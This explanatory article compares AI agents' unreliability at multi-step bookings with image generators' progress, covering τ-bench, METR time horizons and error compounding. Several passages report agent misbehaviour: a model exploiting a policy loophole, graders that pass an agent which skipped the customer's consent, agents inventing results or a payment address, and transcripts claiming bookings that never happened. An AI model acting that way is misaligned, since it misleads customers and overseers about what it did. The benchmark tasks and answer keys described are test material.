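# Why AI agents are unreliable at multi-step online transactions while image generators improve quickly

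## What tool-using agents and image generators are asked to do

A tool-using agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until it finishes the job or gives up. An image generator turns a written description into a picture. By the end of 2025, a common view was that the pictures got visibly better with each release, while agents kept failing at errands, such as changing a flight, that most adults find tedious but easy. Whether that view is right depends a good deal on what each kind of system must do to count as successful.

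### Changing a flight

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests a tool-using agent at the service desk of a simulated airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. One language model acts as the agent, and a second plays the customer. The agent is given a written policy and thirteen functions, which are small programs it can call by name. Six of them write to the airline's database. The rest look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human.

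One reservation in the database is a business-class round trip from Dallas to Los Angeles, leaving on 22 May 2024 and returning on 26 May. If the customer wants to return a day later, the agent first asks for the user ID and reservation number, because the policy requires both before any change. It then writes a short piece of structured text that names the function `get_reservation_details` and includes the reservation number. The language model only writes this text; the software around it, called a harness or scaffold, runs the function and adds the returned record to the model's input. The record lists the cabin class, flights, dates, prices, passengers and payment method.

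What the agent may do next depends on that record. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights and allows changes to other flights only if the origin, destination and trip type stay the same. Yao and colleagues left the agent, not the database functions, to enforce these rules, so a forbidden change can go through without an error message. Here the record shows business class, and the agent calls `search_direct_flight` for 27 May, which returns a list of flights with departure times and the seats left and price for each cabin. The agent has to drop the flights with no business seats, offer the others, and ask which gift card or credit card should cover the difference in price. Then it must list the details of the change and wait for an explicit "yes".

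The agent then takes its first state-changing action, one that alters a record instead of reading it. It calls `update_reservation_flights` with the reservation, flights and payment method. The call updates the database and returns the new record, and the agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed.

In one transcript from this simulation, GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, took eleven actions to book a trip from New York to Seattle. It sent the customer seven messages and made four function calls, and only the last call wrote to the database. The customer turned down two direct flights as too early, so the agent had to search again for connections. She also wanted to pay with two travel certificates, but the policy allowed only one.

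An agent makes several decisions in each function call. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes between deciding whether to call a function, which one to call, which parameters it needs, and what value to give each. A correctly formatted call can still contain a wrong value, such as a date that is off by a day.

### Functions and browsers

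Where a business offers no such functions to outside software, an agent has to use the website as a person would. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes two ways of doing this. The agent can work from screenshots, responding to each with a click, a keystroke or a scroll, or it can read the page's document object model (DOM), the tree of elements from which a browser draws the page.

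Whether an agent should read a web page's code or take screenshots depends on the task. Reading the code makes each interaction quick, but the code is long, and every token (a word or fragment of a word) the model reads costs money. Screenshots are slower but use fewer tokens. Anthropic's engineers found it more efficient for Claude to take text from the code when summarising Wikipedia, and to use screenshots when finding a laptop case on Amazon.

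To change the flight through a web page instead of with one call to `update_reservation_flights`, an agent must find the booking, find the button for changes, open the calendar, pick the date, scroll, choose the flight, decline a seat upgrade and fill in the card details. The page may also change while the agent is working, through a pop-up or a sold-out fare, and the agent must notice that from the next screenshot. A function call, by contrast, has named fields, and some mistakes in them return an error message. In the simulated airline, an agent that tries to pay with a card missing from the customer's profile is told immediately that the payment method does not exist.

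### Asking for a picture

Suppose a baker types a sentence asking an image generator for a poster for a new shop, with a croissant, the shop's name and the opening date. Many services first pass the sentence to a language model, which rewrites it as a fuller description of the layout, light and lettering. The language model does more in some systems, such as Google's Nano Banana Pro, which *The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) describes as a strong image model joined to a capable language model that directs it and looks up information as needed. Mollick tried it by requesting an image of otter scientists at a whiteboard explaining his long-running test of image generators, and the system had to search for information about that test first.

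Image generators make pictures in one of two main ways. The first is diffusion. In training, engineers add random noise to many captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise the network predicts, often over tens of steps, with the prompt guiding each one. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture and expand it to full size at the end.

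The second method treats a picture much like text. An encoder divides the picture into small regions and replaces each with a code from a fixed list. To make a new picture, the model generates codes one at a time, basing each on the prompt and all the codes before it, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. Some systems combine the two methods.

Both methods involve chance, so the same prompt gives a different picture on each run. Services often use this to offer several candidates at once. The baker keeps one and ignores the rest, or changes the wording and tries again.

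### How the two jobs differ

Each of the agent's steps depends on information that earlier steps got from the outside world. The agent uses the user ID to find the reservation, the reservation to work out which cabin rule applies, the rule to decide what to search for, and the search results to tell the customer the options. A misreading at any step affects every later one, which Anthropic gives as one reason why agents are harder to test than plain question-answering. An image generator also works in many dependent steps, either removing noise in rounds or producing codes in a series, but it doesn't deal with a customer, database or website between them.

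The baker can also check the work more easily than the airline's customer. The whole image is on the screen, so the baker can quickly spot a misspelt name. The customer sees only what the agent says, because the simulation hides the agent's exchanges with the database. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. A transcript can end with the agent saying it has booked the flight when the database contains no reservation.

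Replacing a bad picture takes a few seconds and a little computing, provided nobody has printed it. Under the airline's policy, a customer can cancel any unflown reservation within 24 hours of booking. After that, cancellation depends on the cabin, on insurance and on whether the airline itself cancelled. Customers can add checked bags but not remove them, and they lose any unspent balance when they use a travel certificate. An agent's mistake may therefore be reversible for a day, or not at all, depending on which field it got wrong.

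A near miss is often more useful in an image than in a booking. A picture of a croissant lit from the wrong side is still usable. In the Seattle booking, the customer wanted the cheapest connection that left after 11 am, which cost $255. Another connection left an hour earlier that evening and cost $261. If GPT-4o had booked that one, it would have scored zero, the same as for booking nothing. Real customers are more forgiving about six dollars, though not about the wrong day. Some image requests also leave no room for near misses, since a poster with the wrong opening date is as useless as a ticket with the wrong date.

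### Benchmarks, graders and saturation

A grader assigned that zero. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, and the grader does the scoring. It can be a program, a second language model that works from written criteria, or a person. Programs are cheap and give repeatable scores, but they tend to reject valid answers that do not match the expected pattern. Language models and people are better at grading open-ended work, but they cost more and their scores are less consistent.

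In the simulated airline the grader is a program. After the conversation it compares the database with the single correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. Yao and colleagues multiply the two results:

r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is 0 or 1, so one failure brings the whole task to zero. This strict score differs from a partial score, which gives credit for each requirement met. Researchers still score the database strictly. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) used 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with four simulated personalities for each task, and required an exact match with the expected database every time.

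Strict grading can still be wrong. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can break the policy by making the right change without asking for the customer's "yes" and still score 1. Anthropic reports the opposite error. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of a τ²-bench flight task and used it to offer the customer a better solution than the expected answer, but the grader marked it as a failure. The 2024 policy leaves room for a similar workaround. A basic economy passenger cannot change flights but can change cabin, so an agent could upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight.

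Pictures have no single correct final state, so their graders are mostly language models that answer questions about the content, or people who say which of two pictures they prefer. People usually keep the best of several generated pictures, so pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a suitable measure for image generators. For an agent at a service desk, the better measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

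A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates good systems. Anthropic advises starting with tasks that agents mostly fail and, once the pass rate is high, keeping those tasks only to check that nothing has broken. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) avoids saturation by setting no maximum score. A model keeps proposing ideas in answer to a scientific question until one is repetitive or incoherent, and its score is the number of valid ideas. Most benchmarks do have a maximum, so a near-perfect score on an old image test and a middling score on a new agent test may reflect differences between the tests as much as between the systems.

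### Where the contrast came from

The products that prompted the comparison came out in 2025. OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent, in January and ChatGPT agent in July. It added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March, and Google released Nano Banana in August and Nano Banana Pro in November. Anyone with a subscription could ask an agent to book a flight and an image generator to make a poster.

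The more general observation, that tasks are easy or hard for AI in an order people do not expect, is older. It is usually called the "jagged frontier", a name from a study that first circulated in 2023 and was later published as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The frontier is the uneven line between tasks where AI assistance helps and tasks where it does harm, even when they look equally difficult to the people doing them. The study randomly assigned 758 people at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. On a managerial task chosen because it lay beyond those abilities, GPT-4 users were 19% less likely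 than the others to reach a correct solution.

The original frontier was about people working with one model at one point in time, not about agents acting alone or rates of improvement. The term is now used more broadly. Mathur and colleagues list five senses of it in recent papers, including larger models doing worse than smaller ones on some tests and accuracy collapsing past a certain level of complexity. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, illustrates it with an agent that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. The agent sometimes gave out a payment address it had made up, and it sold metal objects at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost.

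The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as "jagged". It lists generating photorealistic images among the things AI systems do very well, and recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the things they struggle with. A large panel of experts made this summary judgement in February 2026, and it does not measure the two abilities on a common scale.

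It also dates quickly. According to the same report, coding agents can reliably finish some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Progress in coding may not carry over to booking, but agents in general have advanced a great deal since the first of these tests. Image generators were once weak too. Mollick compares Nano Banana Pro's version of his otters, which has coherent words and no major misspellings, with what he got for "otter on a plane using wifi" in 2021. Any claim about what agents cannot do therefore needs a date and the name of a model. The GPT-4o model that booked the flight to Seattle is more than two years old, and OpenAI has replaced it several times.

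## How small error rates add up over many steps

GPT-4o took eleven actions to book the trip to Seattle, and one wrong flight number in the last of them would have brought its score to zero. The longer a task is, the more chances an agent has to make such a mistake. Three assumptions make it easy to work out how fast those chances add up. The agent gets each step right with the same probability p, a mistake at one step does not change the odds at another, and any mistake ruins the task. The agent then gets two steps right with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and a whole task of n steps with probability

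success = p^n

Suppose a purchase takes 20 steps, from the first search to the confirmed order. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 82% of such purchases, and one that gets 99.9% right completes 98%. To complete 99% of them, an agent must get about 99.95% of steps right (0.99^(1/20) ≈ 0.9995), which is one mistake in 2,000 steps. When errors are this rare, the chance of failure is close to the number of steps multiplied by the error rate, so a task twice as long requires about half the error rate to be completed as often.

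| Accuracy per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.95% | 99% | 95% | 1,386 steps |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it lets an agent finish tasks ten times as long with the same 50% success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Long tests can also mislead, because an agent may score very low for some time and then improve abruptly. For example, success on the 20-step purchase more than doubles when accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99%. The formula applies poorly to image generators, because a slightly wrong patch rarely makes a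 whole picture useless.

### Several attempts at one task

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then over k attempts

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes pass@k as measuring whether an agent can complete a task when allowed retries, and pass^k as measuring whether its success is reproducible.

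The same system can look strong or weak depending on which measure is used. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds (pass@4) is 87%, while the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is under 3%. Pass@4 fits someone who asks for four pictures and keeps the best, but a buyer who has an agent place the same order every week needs every order to be right. Even an agent that gets 99% of orders right has only a 59% chance of going 52 weeks without a wrong one.

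Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, is only useful to someone who can recognise the good attempt and discard the others. People can do this with pictures at a glance. A buyer cannot easily do it with purchases, because four completed attempts produce four orders unless the agent stops before paying and lets the buyer choose.

Testers estimate both quantities by running each task more than k times. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, there are 70 ways to pick four of the runs, and 15 of those contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 for that task is 15/70, or 21%. Substituting the observed rate of 6/8 into p^4 would give 32%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

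On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts but on only 25% when all eight attempts had to work. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) labels the second figure "pass@8", which is easy to misread because pass@8 normally means that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, a rate that cannot be lower than the single-attempt rate.

### When tasks differ in difficulty

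That retail result also does not fit the formula, since 0.61^8 is about 2%, not 25%. The formula holds for one task with one probability of success, whereas a benchmark score is an average over many tasks.

Suppose an agent always succeeds on half the tasks in a benchmark and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest. Its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task is 100% for the first half and 0.6^8, or 1.7%, for the second, so its pass^8 is the average of the two, about 51%. Raising its average success rate of 80% to the eighth power gives only 17%. This second method gives a lower figure whenever success rates differ between tasks.

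In the extreme case, an agent always succeeds on 40% of tasks and never on the remaining 60%. Pass@4 (at least one success in four attempts) and pass^4 (success in all four) are then both 40%. Retrying a failed task doesn't help, and a task that worked once will work every time.

When an agent repeats the same task, its runs usually end the same way, but not always. METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable AI models are, runs each task several times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about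 60% expected if the runs were independent.

An average success rate is a poor guide for someone who places the same order every week. An agent that averages 80% on a benchmark might get that order right every week or wrong every week, so the buyer would learn more from a few supervised trials than from the benchmark.

### Time horizons and the half-life model

Two agents may divide the same job into different steps, which makes step counts an awkward measure of task length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used human time instead. They timed skilled people on each task, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. These lengths describe how difficult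 a task is, and the AI usually spends much less time on it than a person does. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon does not directly measure how well a model can shop.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a very simple rule could explain these curves. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got. Survival analysts call this chance the hazard rate, and a constant hazard rate produces the same curve as radioactive decay:

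success = 2^(−t/T50)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and T50 is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as its half-life. The formula has the same form as p^n, with each minute of human work as a step. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole. If so, agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. His formula also fixes every other horizon once the 50% horizon is known. The horizon for a success rate q is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times T50:

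- 80% success: 0.322 × T50
- 90% success: about one seventh of T50
- 99% success: about one seventieth of T50

The rule fit the best model in the original data reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the noise. The rule fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the graph mixed people of different ability.

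Ord's rule fits a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, much less well. METR (2026) put the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on its original suite, which by the rule implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. The 95% confidence interval on the 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the low end would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, so this case alone is weak evidence against the rule.

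Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was also much shorter than Ord's rule would give. METR (2026) gave the model a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, which under the rule implies an 80% horizon of almost four hours, but METR's figure was only a little over an hour. Both of METR's figures came from a suite of 228 tasks, enlarged from 170 in January 2026 (METR, 2026). In November, METR added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

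### What the gap between the horizons can mean

One reading is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, which adds one parameter, k, to Ord's formula:

success = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Because of these results, Ord gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. But a k of 0.6 gives Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, while METR's figure is 27 minutes, which would require a k of about 0.48. Ord wrote that the discrepancy puzzled him.

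The same curve can arise even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes for a given agent, and half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. The agent's 50% horizon over the whole collection is just under two hours, because at that length it fails nearly all the hard tasks and few of the easy ones. Its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, although a single half-life would predict 38. As t increases, easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes, so the average hazard falls. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

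Zhao shows that any curve of the kind METR fits could come from a mixture of constant hazards if the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is well under a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR therefore couldn't tell from the curve whether the hazard within each task falls, stays constant or rises, however much data of this kind it collected.

Repeated runs can help to separate these cases. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a 30-minute task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a 60-minute task is to succeed, even if hazards differ between tasks. The equivalent single task is more than twice as long if hazards fall during a task, and less than twice as long if they rise. In Zhao's median estimates for leading models, it is only about 1.3 or 1.4 times as long, which is evidence for rising hazards and against Hamilton's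 reading.

Those estimates assume that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed, that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer. In the original suite, the intervals for all five leading models excluded a constant or falling hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the enlarged suite, the intervals for nine of ten models did so in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which people had been timed. The result might also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs, with no change in hazard during a task. The paper is a preprint by one author, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and checked the proofs himself.

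METR's method of fitting probably widens the gap as well. It describes each AI model's results with a two-parameter logistic curve:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

METR's curve uses a single slope, β, for both easy and hard tasks. Models sometimes fail very short tasks that the curve predicts they will almost certainly complete, and these failures flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve has a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% one. When METR counted every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. In March 2026, METR also corrected a fitting mistake that had tended to lower 80% horizons. The 27-minute figure dates from before that correction.

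The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed for a curved relationship between the two and found that difficulty for an AI barely changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. If a 3-minute task is about as hard for an AI as a 30-minute one, a small change in success rates could move an 80% horizon of 27 minutes a long way within that range.

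The short 80% horizon seems to reflect uneven tasks and an inflexible curve more than what happens to an agent halfway through a job. It still shows that a single half-life can't describe the whole suite. Anyone who estimates what an agent can do reliably from its 50% horizon will probably be too optimistic.

The estimates are least certain at the high success rates a buyer would want. For Claude Opus 4.5, the half-life rule gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a logistic curve through the two published horizons gives about 7 seconds. Neither figure is a measurement, as METR does not publish 99% horizons. One of its researchers estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

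### Recovery and irreversible steps

Both p^n and the half-life rule assume that any mistake makes the whole task fail, but an agent that notices a mistake can often go back and fix it, as people do when they see the wrong month on a calendar. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none. Its success rate over 20 steps is then 98%, compared with 82% without repairs.

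Some mistakes are much easier to catch than others. The simulated airline returns an error message immediately if an agent uses the wrong payment card. But it issues an ordinary confirmation for a return flight booked on the wrong day, and an agent that misread the date will probably take that as a sign of success.

Errors also become harder to undo once an agent takes a state-changing action. Before then, it can usually discard a bad search or a wrong form easily. After payment it may need a refund, which the seller may refuse. The steps of a purchase therefore differ in importance, although the formula treats them equally. A check just before payment is especially useful, because the same check afterward would only show the buyer what had gone wrong. Suppose a purchase takes 20 steps, each 99% accurate, with payment last. If a review just before payment finds and repairs 80% of the orders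 that have gone wrong, overall success rises from 82% to about 96%.

### Correlated errors

The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. Khanal and colleagues argue that they cluster, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, running each task three times with two kinds of scaffold. They looked for what they call meltdowns, in which an agent repeats the same calls in a loop, contradicts what it saw earlier or invents results. Their method detects a meltdown by a sudden rise in disorder among the agent's last few choices of tool. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to those models' more ambitious plans.

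Khanal and colleagues expected clustering of mistakes to make success rates fall faster as tasks get longer. That depends on whether confusion adds mistakes or only concentrates them in fewer runs. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong overall, but all its mistakes come in the 5% of runs where it is confused and gets a fifth of its steps wrong. It completes about 95% of 20-step purchases, compared with 82% if the same number of mistakes were spread evenly. Clustering lowers the success rate when the first mistake causes others that would not otherwise have happened.

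The effect of task length varied by type of work in their results. Partial scores fell from 0.90 for the shortest group of software tasks to 0.44 for the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. If every extra minute of human work carried the same risk, both should have dropped steeply, so the kind of work evidently matters as well.

### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

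Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models' mistakes cause further mistakes. They gave the models the knowledge and the plan needed for a long task, so that a failure would reflect poor execution rather than poor reasoning. The models became more likely to make a mistake when their context, the text they process, contained their own mistakes from earlier turns, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A long context alone did not explain the effect, and larger models were no less prone to it.

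Self-conditioning matters for agents that can recover from mistakes. Under a strict score with no recovery, the first mistake fails the task, so later errors don't change the result. When an agent can recover, a wrong search normally stays in the model's input even after the agent has corrected it. If that makes the next steps less accurate, recovery helps less than the earlier calculation suggests.

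Newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may be less prone to self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues call this process thinking, and in their experiments it reduced self-conditioning and let models carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. A simulated booking is harder in one respect, because it runs over many turns, and a customer and a database supply new information between turns.

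METR's data cannot show whether the problem has gone away in such work. Zhao estimates rising hazards for five leading models from the original suite, including OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and GPT-5. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if long tasks were harder, minute for minute, than short ones. To find out which explanation is right, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths, and deliberately inserting errors.

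## Tests in simulated customer service

To measure how often real agents book the wrong flight, researchers have to test them on many tasks whose right outcome they know in advance. Such tasks are fairly easy to find in customer service, because most requests end in a change to a company's records or a refusal to change them. Yao and colleagues built τ-bench on this idea at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. According to Sierra's *𝜏-Bench leaderboard*, Anthropic, OpenAI and the developers of the Qwen models have quoted τ-bench results when releasing new models.

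### How τ-bench works

The original test has 50 tasks at the simulated airline and 115 at an online shop. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The shop's agent can call seven functions that change records and six that only read them. As at the airline, the agent has to enforce the company's written policy itself.

The language model that plays the customer follows a private instruction describing who the customer is, what she wants and what she will settle for. The agent can't see this instruction, so it has to get the facts by asking the customer.

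Each task also comes with a list of the calls that a correct agent would make. The grader runs these calls on a fresh copy of the database to produce the correct final state. The agent can look things up in any order and any number of times, provided its final records match that state.

In one airline task, a customer named Mia Li wants to change her latest booking to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline can't change the booking, she wants to cancel it and book again. The simulated time is 3 pm on 15 May 2024, and her record shows that she bought a basic economy ticket at 6 pm the day before.

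The airline's policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy tickets or changes of destination, so she cannot change her flight. She can still cancel because she bought the ticket 21 hours ago, within the 24-hour limit. The agent should explain that it cannot change the flight, then cancel the reservation once she agrees and book a new one.

An agent can fail this task in several ways:

- It skips the cabin check and calls `update_reservation_flights`. The database accepts the change, but the old reservation should have been cancelled.
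- It misreads the purchase time and refuses to cancel, so the database stays as it was.
- It cancels and rebooks correctly, then sends a travel certificate as an apology. Her profile now holds money that the airline did not owe her.
- It charges the new ticket to a payment method she did not choose.

All four score zero. In 2024, GPT-4o completed 35% of airline tasks and 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but many of the airline tasks contained mistakes.

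### When the customer also has tools

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the airline and the shop and added a telecom company, where the simulated customer has 30 functions for inspecting and operating a simulated phone. To fix a faulty phone, the agent can turn on roaming in the company's system, but it has to talk the customer through any steps on the phone itself, such as switching off airplane mode.

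The researchers used a program to build the telecom tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with code that creates it, tool calls that repair it, and a check that the repair worked. Combining the faults produced 2,285 tasks, of which the researchers used 114. The grader checks whether the phone works at the end, so nobody has to write out the right answer by hand.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, completed 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. Barres and colleagues then let the agent operate the phone itself, with no customer involved. Success rates were lower when the agent had to guide a customer, by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Much of the difficulty therefore came from giving instructions and keeping track of what the customer had done.

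Success also fell as tasks required more actions. When the customer operated the phone, success was close to zero on tasks that required more than seven actions. This resembles the build-up of errors that p^n predicts, but the longest tasks were also more complicated. Most were about picture messages, which can depend on several other services working first.

### Banking and voice

In March 2026 Sierra released a third version, *𝜏³-Bench* (2026), which corrected many of the older tasks and added a bank and a voice test. Harbor, a platform for running agent tests, lists 375 tasks in four domains in *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026).

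In Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, the bank's policy is spread over 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens, and the average task involves 18.6 documents and 9.5 function calls. Many of the agent's functions appear only in the documents, and the agent has to find and unlock them before use, according to the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its own version of the test. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. Two policies interact, so an agent that handles the requests in the wrong order leaves incorrect records.

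The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about a quarter of the banking tasks. When Sierra provided the relevant documents, success rose only to about 40%, so difficulty finding them explained just part of the failures.

The voice test reuses tasks from the older domains but replaces typed messages with a phone call. The simulated caller may have an accent, sit in a noisy café and interrupt. If the agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, it cannot confirm who is calling and the rest of the task fails. At launch, the voice agents Sierra tested completed 26–38% of tasks in these conditions and 31–51% with clean audio. The best voice result rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, according to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*. The best text agents scored about 85%.

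### Scores by domain

In Sierra's figures from May 2026, success rates are high in the older domains and low in banking. The table gives the rates for success on a single attempt (pass^1) and on all four of four attempts (pass^4). A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Domain | Model and date | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-4.1, June 2025 | 74% | – |
| Airline | GPT-4.1, June 2025 | 56% | – |
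| Telecom | GPT-4.1, June 2025 | 34% | – |
| Airline, retail, telecom | Leading models, May 2026 | over 80% | – |
| Banking | GPT-5.2, March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Banking | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 37.4% | 20.6% |

The missing pass^4 figures matter because an agent with a pass^1 of 80% could have a pass^4 anywhere from about 41% to 80%, depending on how much its success rate varies between tasks.

In banking, GPT-5.5 was more consistent than GPT-5.2 as well as more accurate. GPT-5.2's pass^4 was a little over a third of its pass^1, while GPT-5.5's was more than half. Some of the improvement may come from the set-up, since Sierra ran the later models at maximum reasoning effort and let them choose how to search. Models released since May could do better still.

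### Mistakes in the answer key

Some of the early failures came from errors in the test itself. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task by hand. They corrected the expected actions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and made 18 such corrections in retail.

In one airline task, the customer complained about a delay but did not want to change or cancel the flight. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key included a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the rules scored zero. In a retail task, the expected answer was to exchange an item for the same item. The reviewers also found 31 airline and 53 retail instructions that left out something important, such as which of two credit cards the customer meant when only one counted as correct.

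The faults in the 24 airline tasks affected scores somewhat less than that count suggests. One correction removes unneeded searches and arithmetic from the expected steps, and another accepts the same three updates in a different order. Neither should change the score from a grader that compares final databases. If all 24 tasks had been impossible, no agent that followed the policy could have scored above 52%, but Cuadron and colleagues put the maximum at about 70%.

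At least one correction to the answer key is debatable. When a customer claims that someone has already approved a cancellation by phone, the agent in the original key looks up the booking and leaves it unchanged, while in the corrected key it cancels on the customer's word. An airline might reasonably prefer the original answer.

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on both versions, and again on the corrected version with their own safeguard added. Each figure is an average over three runs.

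| Domain and model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Corrected tasks with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 78.2% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 80.3% |
| Retail, Qwen3-Thinking | 64.3% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 77.1% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

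GPT-5's failure rate on the airline tasks dropped from 55% to 21% with no change to the model, which moved from last place among the three to first. Some of the drop came from clearer customer instructions, which make a task easier as well as fairer. Even so, the original airline scores made GPT-5 look much worse at the job than it was.

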